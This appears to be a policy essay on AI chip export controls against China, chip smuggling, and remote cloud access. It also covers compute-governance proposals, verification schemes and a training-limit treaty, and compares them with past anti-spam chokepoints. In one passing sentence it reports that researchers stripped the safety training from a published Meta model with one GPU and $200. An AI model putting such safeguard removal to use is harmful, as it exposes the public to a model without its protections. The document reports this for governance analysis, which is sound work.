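Chipmaking begins with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print the finest patterns, using extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, uses them to manufacture processors for Nvidia and most of Nvidia's rivals. The processor then goes into a package with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. Cloud companies buy many of the finished chips, install them in data centres and rent them out.

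| Stage | Main suppliers | Possible substitutes | Governments with direct authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Older machines from ASML or Japanese makers | Netherlands |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Samsung and Intel, or SMIC in China | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT in China, which is still building up production | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia | AMD and Google, or Huawei in China | United States |
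| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Smaller and Chinese cloud companies | United States, and the country where the data centre stands |

Nvidia is probably the easiest of the dominant chip suppliers to replace, at least for a buyer who can deal with other American companies. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its own AI processors, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. Those processors had the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, an older chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement. But TSMC also makes Google's processors, so a buyer who switches to them still depends on Taiwan and ASML.

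Replacing ASML or TSMC takes years. China has had a strong reason to do so since October 2022, yet in 2025 its companies were still buying large numbers of smuggled foreign chips.

The United States can also regulate foreign companies, because their products depend on American technology. Its "foreign direct product" rules require a licence for some chips made abroad with American tools or software. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that such a chip remains subject to American export controls even after a foreign company builds it into a server.

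### Which chips could China buy?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, computers that contained them, chipmaking equipment, and supplies for supercomputers, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule.

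Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia processors reached China legally in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s built to stay under the American limits. At that stage the controls restricted the quality of the chips China could buy much more than the number.

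BIS then tried to close gaps further up the supply chain. In December 2024 it tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment and foreign-made products. In January 2025 it told chip factories and packaging companies to check more carefully whose chips they were making.

That month the outgoing Biden administration also published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into tiers and set licensing requirements for advanced chips by tier. It would also have controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

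Policy on Nvidia's weaker chips changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence even for the H20, then agreed in July to grant licences. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the considerably more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put that decision into its rules in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The buyer also had to prevent unauthorised people from using them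 remotely.

More Chinese companies had obtained licences by July, but chip deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Each company's American licence probably covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

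By the autumn, China was restricting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips more tightly than the United States was restricting their export, to reduce its dependence on American technology. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, but about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Even if all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would have been only a sixth of the number in Hong Kong.

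Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

### How many chips were smuggled?

Smugglers usually get servers to China through a company in a third country that can buy them legally. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Super Micro, over one alleged operation of this kind. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion of AI servers to a company in Bangkok, supposedly for data centres in Thailand. The conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels from genuine servers, then stuck the labels on dummies to fool inspectors.

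The $2.5 billion is the value of what the intermediary bought, and nobody has shown that all of it reached China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026) reports that prosecutors specifically allege the diversion of about $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. The defendants have not been convicted.

Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed the Bangkok company lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space its servers would need. Nvidia replied that a young company's plans for growth were not a warning sign, since such a company could use the servers to raise money for the space. A seller who accepts that argument cannot learn much from a buyer's current size, so the only reliable check is to find out later where the servers are.

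Trade records can also help detect smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as countries recording different countries of origin, but a sixfold difference is unusually large.

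The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the computing power smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI started with indictments and press investigations, which pointed to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. This was about a quarter of what China had obtained legally or made itself, so those sources would have supplied roughly 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled gives a total of about 1.9 million, of which smuggled chips would make up about a third. The range is wide because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Its lower end is slightly below the documented figure, presumably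 because some of the hardware in those cases may never have reached China.

Prosecutions have increased. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In October the authorities arrested a California businessman for allegedly sending more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. A month earlier, Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of newer Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

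These cases took a long time. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia, in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June, the same month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later opened a criminal investigation but had announced no charges by November 2026, when the two departments described the case. In that time, a smuggler could sell many servers through another company.

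### Renting a chip in another country

A Chinese company can also use chips in a foreign data centre over the internet. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised for years that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The exception applied to exporters whose chips were going to a data centre where a Chinese company would use more than half the computing power.

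In November 2026, Nvidia set its own limit by telling data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If every chip earned the same rent, an operator with 100,000 chips could still rent 49,000 to Chinese customers.

A cloud provider knows which account rented the machines, who paid, how many chips the customer used and for how long. It can also measure electricity use and network traffic. If a customer keeps thousands of connected chips busy for weeks, it may well be training a large model. But the provider may not be able to see what the customer is computing, especially if the customer rents whole machines and encrypts its data. The account holder may also be a reseller or a subsidiary acting for somebody else.

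In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The proposal drew on presidential orders about malicious cyber activity and AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, 2024).

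A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 took a different approach, by controlling chips according to who will use them. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of those companies. It counts computing power with a score that BIS already used for chips:

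score = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, and multiplying 1,980 by eight gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, or about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Data centres that share work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large training run between two connected buildings. But the rule seems to let a Chinese company rent 700 chips at each of 20 unconnected sites, provided the sites have no other customers from the restricted countries. Those chips would be little use for training one very large model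 but could run an existing model for many users.

Exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning that the sale may be illegal. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a presumption that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The rule also covers indirect customers, so a data centre may have to ask a reseller about its clients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to that information.

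Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. It also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters do not need these licences if they report their shipments each month.

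The rule works through exports and transfers of chips, so it seems not to stop a Chinese company from renting machines inside the United States. Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud access. WilmerHale notes that Congress has not passed the bill, and that BIS has now claimed some of this power without it.

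The government also seems divided. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Meanwhile, three people told The Information that the head of BIS had been pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

### Following a chip after the sale

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The White House had given lawmakers suggestions on the bills but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

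The AI Overwatch Act would, for at least 18 months, bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200. The bill also has provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely through foreign data centres, which would give Congress's backing to at least part of what BIS has already attempted.

The Match Act would have American officials first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over controls on chipmaking machines, then apply controls to foreign companies directly. An earlier version would have barred ASML's staff from maintaining restricted machines already in China. The later version would require them to get American permission, which is a significant concession because chip factories rely on suppliers to keep such complicated machines running.

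The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to track their location or monitor inventory. Nvidia and other companies had argued that this was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use its tracking software. The announcement undermines the claim that tracking is impractical, but it does not show that the software would catch smugglers, who might disconnect or tamper with a server.

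Location tracking could have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case if the genuine ones had reported their location from China. Tracking would not identify a Chinese customer who rents a chip that stays in Malaysia.

### Did the controls slow China or encourage it to replace American chips?

China probably had much less computing power than it would have had without the controls. Huawei reportedly made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B AI chips in 2024, a fifth of the number of Nvidia processors that reached China legally. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst estimated that China's total, including access to Western clouds, was equivalent to 2.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The Google processors that Broadcom shipped in a single quarter provide about 75% of that computing power. A colleague estimated that China's AI companies needed the equivalent of 2.8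 million H100s, but described much of the calculation as guesswork.

How far behind a shortage leaves a country depends on how fast supply is growing:

delay in years = log(purchases without controls ÷ purchases with controls) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If controls cut a country's purchases to 25% of what they would have been, and both amounts grew at that rate, the country would be about 18 months behind. The actual percentage for China is unknown because nobody can observe how many chips it would have bought without the controls.

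Opponents argue that the controls sped up the growth of China's own industry. Tiahrt (2026), a former congressman, makes this case in the opinion piece *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, citing a second-hand figure of 572,000 Huawei AI chips for the first half of 2026. If that figure is comparable with the 2024 one, Huawei's rate has risen almost sixfold. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, says Huawei has improved enough that Chinese buyers don't need to smuggle Nvidia's products.

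Manufacturing capacity is growing too. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that this would be enough to meet much of China's demand for processors. But a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, and a shortage of it has probably kept Huawei from assembling as many chips as SMIC's output would allow.

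The evidence that the controls slowed China is stronger for the period up to 2025. Buyers would have had little reason to pay smugglers if domestic chips had been as good and as plentiful. Huawei's growth since then supports the argument about substitution, but it does not show that selling more American chips would prevent substitution. Beijing restricted imports of the H200 after Washington allowed them, which suggests that Beijing would have protected Huawei's market anyway.

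The effect also depends on what the United States restricts. A ban on chips gives Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, whereas a ban on chipmaking machines makes it harder for SMIC to make Huawei's chips. The ban on machines has been far from complete, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Some of the machines it sells there make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so the revenue does not measure how much the sales help Huawei.

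The quality of Chinese AI models is also an unreliable measure of how well the controls work. Developers can make up for a shortage of chips with more efficient methods, published research or the outputs of other companies' models. They may also have trained on smuggled or rented chips. A Chinese model nearly as good as the best American ones could therefore mean either that the controls failed to restrict computing power or that its developers managed with less.

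### China's hold on rare earths and gallium

China controls most of the supply of rare earths, a group of metals that American industry needs for powerful magnets and other products. It mines 60% of the world's rare earths and refines 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in Fitzgerald (2026), *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*. Opening mines elsewhere would therefore help only if somebody also built refineries to process the ore.

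China also produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, used in some semiconductors, but only 36% of mined antimony. These US Geological Survey estimates appear in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). A buyer that China refuses to supply is far more likely to find antimony elsewhere than gallium.

In December 2024 China responded to American chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It introduced controls on some rare earths in April 2025 and greatly expanded them in October, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The two governments then reached a truce. In November China suspended the October expansion and the minerals ban. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) in turn suspended for a year a rule that would have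 extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates.

Bloomberg credits China's controls with helping make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. They did so within months, well before American companies could have built new sources of supply. But using the controls also gives customers a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, just as the chip controls give China a reason to support Huawei.

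The truce was under strain by the end of 2026. China's Commerce Ministry said that the American rule on remote access violated understandings between the two presidents, and warned of countermeasures. Even so, on 24 November it extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. It had already extended the pause on the newer rare earth controls to 10 January. Both extensions end before the February deadline for data centres with Chinese customers to obtain licences, so China could let its restrictions return before the American rule takes full effect.

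## Does the lesson from spam carry over to chips and cloud?

The lesson from spam carries over only in part. AI chips come from fewer suppliers than merchant accounts did and take far longer to replace, so a refusal to sell can delay a buyer for longer. But chip smugglers are harder to identify than spam shops, the American government has changed its policy on which buyers to refuse, and chips keep working after delivery. Cloud computing access is more like a merchant account, because the provider can end it at once.

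Few writers seem to have compared spam with AI chips and cloud computing. Those who study compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, usually compare it with uranium. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) comes closest by comparing the history of spam filtering with that of AI agents, but it focuses on how much control users keep over such systems. The comparison here is therefore an inference from two separate histories.

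### The case for controlling compute

Training an AI model can involve thousands of chips processing data for weeks or months. An outsider can't easily tell whether a particular training run will produce a dangerous model. The training data and methods are also hard to control, since anyone can easily copy them once they are public. Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it, so people could run copies almost anywhere.

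*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for acting on the hardware instead. Large data centres are easy to spot, and only about 140 were above 100 megawatts in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, and the supply chain is very concentrated.

A government could also leave ordinary computers alone. The paper estimates that in 2022 AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Spam investigators also had few targets, since they pursued a few dozen businesses, while filters checked every message.

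Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to use this advantage. Governments could keep an international register of AI chips, require cloud companies to report large training runs, or refuse compute to developers who break safety rules. The coauthors disagreed about which of these measures were desirable, and they present many of them as sketches.

### What made an intervention work against spam

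The history of spam suggests five conditions for a working chokepoint. The resource must have few suppliers and be slow to replace, which was true of bank accounts but not of domain names. A supplier, or somebody with power over it, must be within reach and willing to act, as banks were once Visa threatened them with fines. Identifying violators must take little effort, because violators keep coming back. Defenders must also persist, as the software manufacturer did when it pursued every new merchant account.

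The table applies these conditions to the main targets in the spam trade and to AI hardware:

| Resource | Suppliers | Time to replace | Will the owner act? | Identifying violators | Follow-up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | About a dozen willing banks | Days to months | Yes, under threat of fines | Cheap: place a test order | Persistent for software, patchy for pharmacies | Effective if complaints continue |
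| Domain names | Hundreds of registrars | Almost none | Some registrars | Cheap: follow the link | Patchy | Weak |
| Command servers | Many hosting companies | Days, but months to rebuild a lost botnet | Often only under pressure or a court order | Moderate: run the malware | Usually one operation | Temporary |
| Mailboxes | A few large providers | No other route to a given user | Yes | Cheap: automatic checks | Continuous | Strong against senders who need those users |
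| Chips | One or a few firms at each main stage | Years | The US government has wavered | Expensive: long investigations | Uneven | Can delay a country, but not reliably stop one project |
| Cloud computing | A few large firms and many smaller ones | Probably short, if another provider has spare chips | Probably only if the law requires it | Moderate: use is visible, but the real customer may not be | Continuous if providers cooperate | Promising but untested |

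Chips have fewer suppliers than card payments, domain names or command servers did, and those suppliers take longer to replace. According to Sastry and colleagues, ASML's most advanced lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A shop that lost its bank could usually find another within weeks or months. Chipmaking is also more concentrated than the nuclear industry. Some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, whereas each of the civilian goods with nuclear uses covered by international export rules has between six and 59 manufacturers.

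Chips do worse on the owner's willingness to act. In April 2026, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* called American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". President Trump had relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 chip and put a 25% tariff on it. If the government earns money from sales it could refuse, it has an interest in allowing them, much as banks had an interest in keeping pharmacies that paid high fees.

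Investigators have no cheap equivalent of a test order for smuggled chips. At 2025 prices, a single Nvidia H100 cost about $31,000, and buying one from a suspected smuggler would not show where the rest of his stock had gone. Investigators have to follow shipments through several companies and countries, and by the time they have a case, the chips may have been running in China for a year or more. This makes it hard to stop any particular project, since a developer may need only a small part of what smugglers supply. The controls can still limit a country's total supply, because smugglers replaced only some of the chips it could no longer buy legally.

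### Why cloud access resembles a merchant account

A cloud provider keeps possession of its chips and can disconnect a customer immediately. The customer may lose a training run in progress, although they can resume it elsewhere if they have saved the partly trained model. They also have to find another provider with enough spare chips. As with a merchant account, cutting off access therefore works best when few other suppliers will take the customer.

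*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, roughly the position acquiring banks held in the spam trade. A provider has a similar conflict of interest, because it earns more by accepting a doubtful customer. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set the conditions for access and cloud companies should only enforce them. For example, a developer might have to submit an independent audit of its model before renting enough chips to offer the model widely. Their paper compares this with shutting down digital services that host illegal drug markets.

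Visa could fine the bank behind a bad merchant wherever the bank was. No private body has comparable power over every cloud company. The American government comes closest, since it can block shipments of chips to a foreign data centre. But once the chips have arrived, it has less leverage over an owner that doesn't need more of them.

Investigators could test a cloud provider by posing as a customer it ought to refuse. This would be fairly cheap and would show whether the provider checks who its customers are, but it would not reveal customers already using the service through a reseller. Anyone could find a violator in the spam trade by buying something, because the violator was the shop, whereas in cloud computing the violator is another customer and only the provider has the records.

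### Where the comparison breaks down

Spam was a business, and many of its participants left when it stopped paying. A 20% rise in costs would have wiped out the 16.3% profit margin of the pharmacy programme RX-Promotion. A government that considers advanced AI vital to its security can accept much larger losses. Sastry and colleagues put the cost of renting enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations at $100 million or more in 2024, and a large state could pay several times as much.

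This difference matters most for measures that only make chips more expensive. A limit on the number of chips can still slow a state that is willing to pay any price, because paying more does not increase the supply until somebody builds more factories. In addition, many buyers in China are ordinary companies that care about cost, although the state can subsidise them.

The United States is also in a different position from Visa. Visa was a third party whose rules applied to all its banks, and a bank in Latvia or Azerbaijan had to follow them to keep taking cards. Chip controls are one rival's policy towards another. China has no reason to regard them as fair, and it has responded with controls on minerals that American industry needs. No pharmacy could retaliate against Visa in a similar way. The United States also depends on the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose companies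 lose sales when it tightens the rules.

A United States ban on further sales of a chip also differs from a bank's closing of a merchant account because the chips already sold keep running. The shop immediately lost the ability to take cards through the closed account. A chip ban can slow the growth of a country's computing power without reducing what the country already has.

Older chips can still matter after faster ones arrive, because their capacity stays the same even as their share of the world's computing power shrinks. If a country had a million unmonitored chips and a dangerous training run needed 10,000, the country could carry it out with 1% of its stock, however many new chips other countries had under supervision.

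Manufacturers could make a chip behave more like a merchant account by giving it a licence that expires. Sastry and colleagues describe a small processor on the chip that would hold a digital certificate, which a regulator would renew from time to time. Without a valid certificate, the chip would slow down or stop. But hackers might find a way to disable chips that hospitals or power companies relied on, and governments could abuse their ability to shut chips down. Sastry and colleagues suggest considering the idea only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Licences would also do little about chips already sold, because their owners could refuse to install the necessary software.

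### Refusing supply, or checking a promise

Export controls keep chips from a buyer regardless of what it promises to do with them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) defines verification as confirming that somebody is keeping to agreed rules. Like export controls, the spam campaigns relied almost entirely on refusal, since nobody wanted an agreement with GlavMed. Google's rules for bulk senders were closer to verification, because senders who accepted its conditions kept their access and Google checked each message. But Google could refuse the next message from a sender who broke the rules, while a state that breaks an agreement keeps the chips it already has.

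*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that American export controls block harmless uses of chips along with military ones. If the United States could verify how a foreign buyer used its chips, it might be able to sell more of them safely. Verification could also allow two rivals to agree to limit their own AI development, which neither is likely to do if it suspects the other of cheating.

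Baker and colleagues begin with a declaration. Each country would state where its large groups of AI chips are and what they do, using technology that protects commercial and military secrets. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- The chips did the work that the country declared.
- That work complied with the agreement.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- The country has no hidden chips that it could use for a violation.

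A cheat would break the rules in whichever way was least likely to expose him. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, he would build the data centre, and the system would have only about a 20% chance of catching him. Spammers behaved similarly when they moved from .cn domains to .ru.

The paper proposes six largely independent methods of detection. Security features inside the chips could record their activity, separate devices could monitor the traffic between chips, and sensors could measure things such as electricity use. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies could supply the rest. If each method had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and they really were independent, all six together would have an 88% chance:

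chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁶ ≈ 0.88

In practice the chances would not be fully independent. A government that ran a secret project with a small, loyal staff would reduce the value of both whistleblowers and interviews. Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. Their study was a working paper that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

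Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of the timetable in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judging that countries could not verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. In one of their schemes, devices on a data centre's network would record a short code calculated from the data passing through. The code would reveal nothing about the data. Later the developer would supply the full data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and inspected. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the code, run the agreed tests and report only whether the developer had complied.

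The network devices would not have to be as advanced as the AI chips, so countries could make them together or inspect them thoroughly. Harack and colleagues think the devices might take as little as several months to design and install, though they say the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale are unknown. New features inside the chips would take several years to spread, and rivals would struggle to trust them because nobody can examine an entire advanced chip without destroying it.

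The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share authors. Miles Brundage co-wrote the papers by Sastry, Baker and Harack and their respective colleagues, and several other researchers worked on two of the three. The spam studies of 2008 to 2012 also shared authors, but those researchers could later check their estimates against the shops' own accounts, whereas nobody has yet tried to verify a real agreement on AI training.

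### A treaty to limit training

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks developing superhuman AI is likely to end in human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those above 10²². The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much.

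Members would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones through company records, electricity use, inspections and intelligence. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a supervised site. 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed on eight-bit numbers would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could easily carry out a banned training run in secret with that many chips.

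Scher and colleagues explain why it would not be enough for members to report their own chips. Each side would suspect the other of hiding some, and inspectors can't check how a chip is used if they don't know where it is. The spam investigators didn't have to find every bank account, because they could wait for an advertisement and then buy something. A secret training run involves no public advertisement that inspectors could follow in the same way.

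The treaty would answer the objection that one rival sets the chip controls, since both countries would make and enforce the rules. It would still use refusal, through export controls on countries that stayed out. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such an agreement. The two governments did agree in September 2026 to hold talks on advanced AI, but that agreement does not commit them to limiting training.

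*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that international cooperation will be unnecessary. If the United States kept a substantial lead through strong export controls and secure storage of its models, it could regulate the most advanced AI by itself. But Scher and colleagues' rough guess is that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The scale of smuggling is another reason to doubt that refusal alone would be enough.

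### Could developers manage with fewer chips?

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ho and others that put the fall at a factor of three each year:

operations needed after t years = operations needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 three years from now and about 40 in five years, even if chips became no faster. After three years of such progress, the 16 H100s that would now need two years to reach the treaty's upper limit could produce an equally capable model in about four weeks. Improvements can also arrive suddenly. The same study credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, equal to nearly two years of normal progress.

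Sastry and colleagues reply that a given level of ability becomes cheaper to reach, while the most capable models keep needing more compute. A government could therefore still supervise the most capable models after it had lost control of models that match earlier ones. This is persuasive if the greatest dangers come from the newest models, but less so if a particular ability, such as helping somebody design a pathogen, is dangerous in itself and eventually becomes cheap.

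Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on compute or ability can last indefinitely. They see verification as a way to learn what new models can do and prepare defences before those abilities spread. On that view, a chokepoint that delays a dangerous ability by two years is useful if people build protections in that time. McColo's disconnection also gave mail companies time, but they had much better defences available than anyone has against a new pathogen.

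Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research into better algorithms. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But governments would then have to police ideas, and avoiding that was the main attraction of controlling compute. Sastry and colleagues recall that the American government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

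A developer could also spread one training run over many sites, making each site harder to find. Sastry and colleagues regarded training over huge numbers of scattered machines as infeasible in 2024, but Harack and colleagues design their proposals assuming that distributed training will work with little loss of efficiency. The developer would still need the same number of chips. Splitting 10,000 H100s into groups of 16 would take 625 sites, and the hardware would cost more than $300 million. If officials tracked chips from the factory, they might notice purchases on that scale.

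Gaming processors leave a larger gap. The most powerful are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues, and consumers buy them in ordinary shops. Regulators would have to regulate these processors too, get manufacturers to limit their use for AI, or accept that some AI training would escape regulation.

Some harmful uses need very little compute from the start. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and was trained with less than a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. They also describe how researchers removed the safety training from a published Meta model with one graphics processor and $200. These cases resemble extortion spam, which Visa could not stop because the sender needed no merchant account.

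### Would controls drive buyers away?

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called governments' use of chokepoints "weaponized interdependence". A state with authority over the centre of an international network can use that position to gather information about others or cut them off. They also recognised that countries that fear this may try to leave the network or depend on it less.

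Shops could hardly leave the card networks, because most of their customers wanted to pay by card and no pharmacy could build a rival to Visa. But China has the money, engineers and domestic market to attempt its own chip industry. Sastry and colleagues expected American controls to strengthen China's incentive to do so, although they thought a supply chain without American involvement would be extremely hard to build. If China succeeds, the United States loses its power to withhold chips and much of its information about who has them.

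The controls may still be worth using if the delay is valuable enough. But the other side learns from each use which supplies it needs to replace. A government that expects to need leverage in a future crisis so has reason to hold some controls back, particularly those on chipmaking machines, which are harder to replace than finished chips.

Domestic production is a smaller problem for a verified agreement. If China had agreed to limits, its government could require Chinese factories to report their output, just as the United States could require reports from Nvidia. The agreement would depend on inspectors having access to Chinese factories, not on Chinese companies buying American chips. But a government under foreign export controls may be less willing to grant that access. Refusing to sell China chips today could therefore make a later agreement harder to verify, by encouraging production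 that outsiders can't see. It could also make an agreement more attractive to China, if the United States offered access to chips in return.

### Who could challenge the decision?

An effective chokepoint gives its owner power over honest users too. Gamba and colleagues argue that spam filtering improved people's inboxes while outsiders lost much of their ability to challenge how it worked. Early blocklists had fairly open criteria, and a sender could dispute a listing. Mail companies later relied on private filters whose decisions went unexplained, and they worked out standards in an industry group that restricted membership and did not publish its proceedings. Gamba and colleagues do not settle whether better filtering required this loss of accountability.

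Misusing controls on chips and cloud computing could do much more harm than wrongly blocking a newsletter. Sastry and colleagues warn that control over compute could expose trade secrets, help powerful companies shut out competitors or strengthen authoritarian governments. They recommend that regulators leave small-scale computing alone, review their thresholds at least once a year and let the courts examine their decisions. Baker and colleagues suggest that more than one party should have to approve any use of verification equipment to shut chips down. This safeguard, which Visa's complaints procedure lacked, matters more for chips because a mistaken shutdown could interrupt services that millions of people use, while a mistaken complaint to Visa closed one shop's account.
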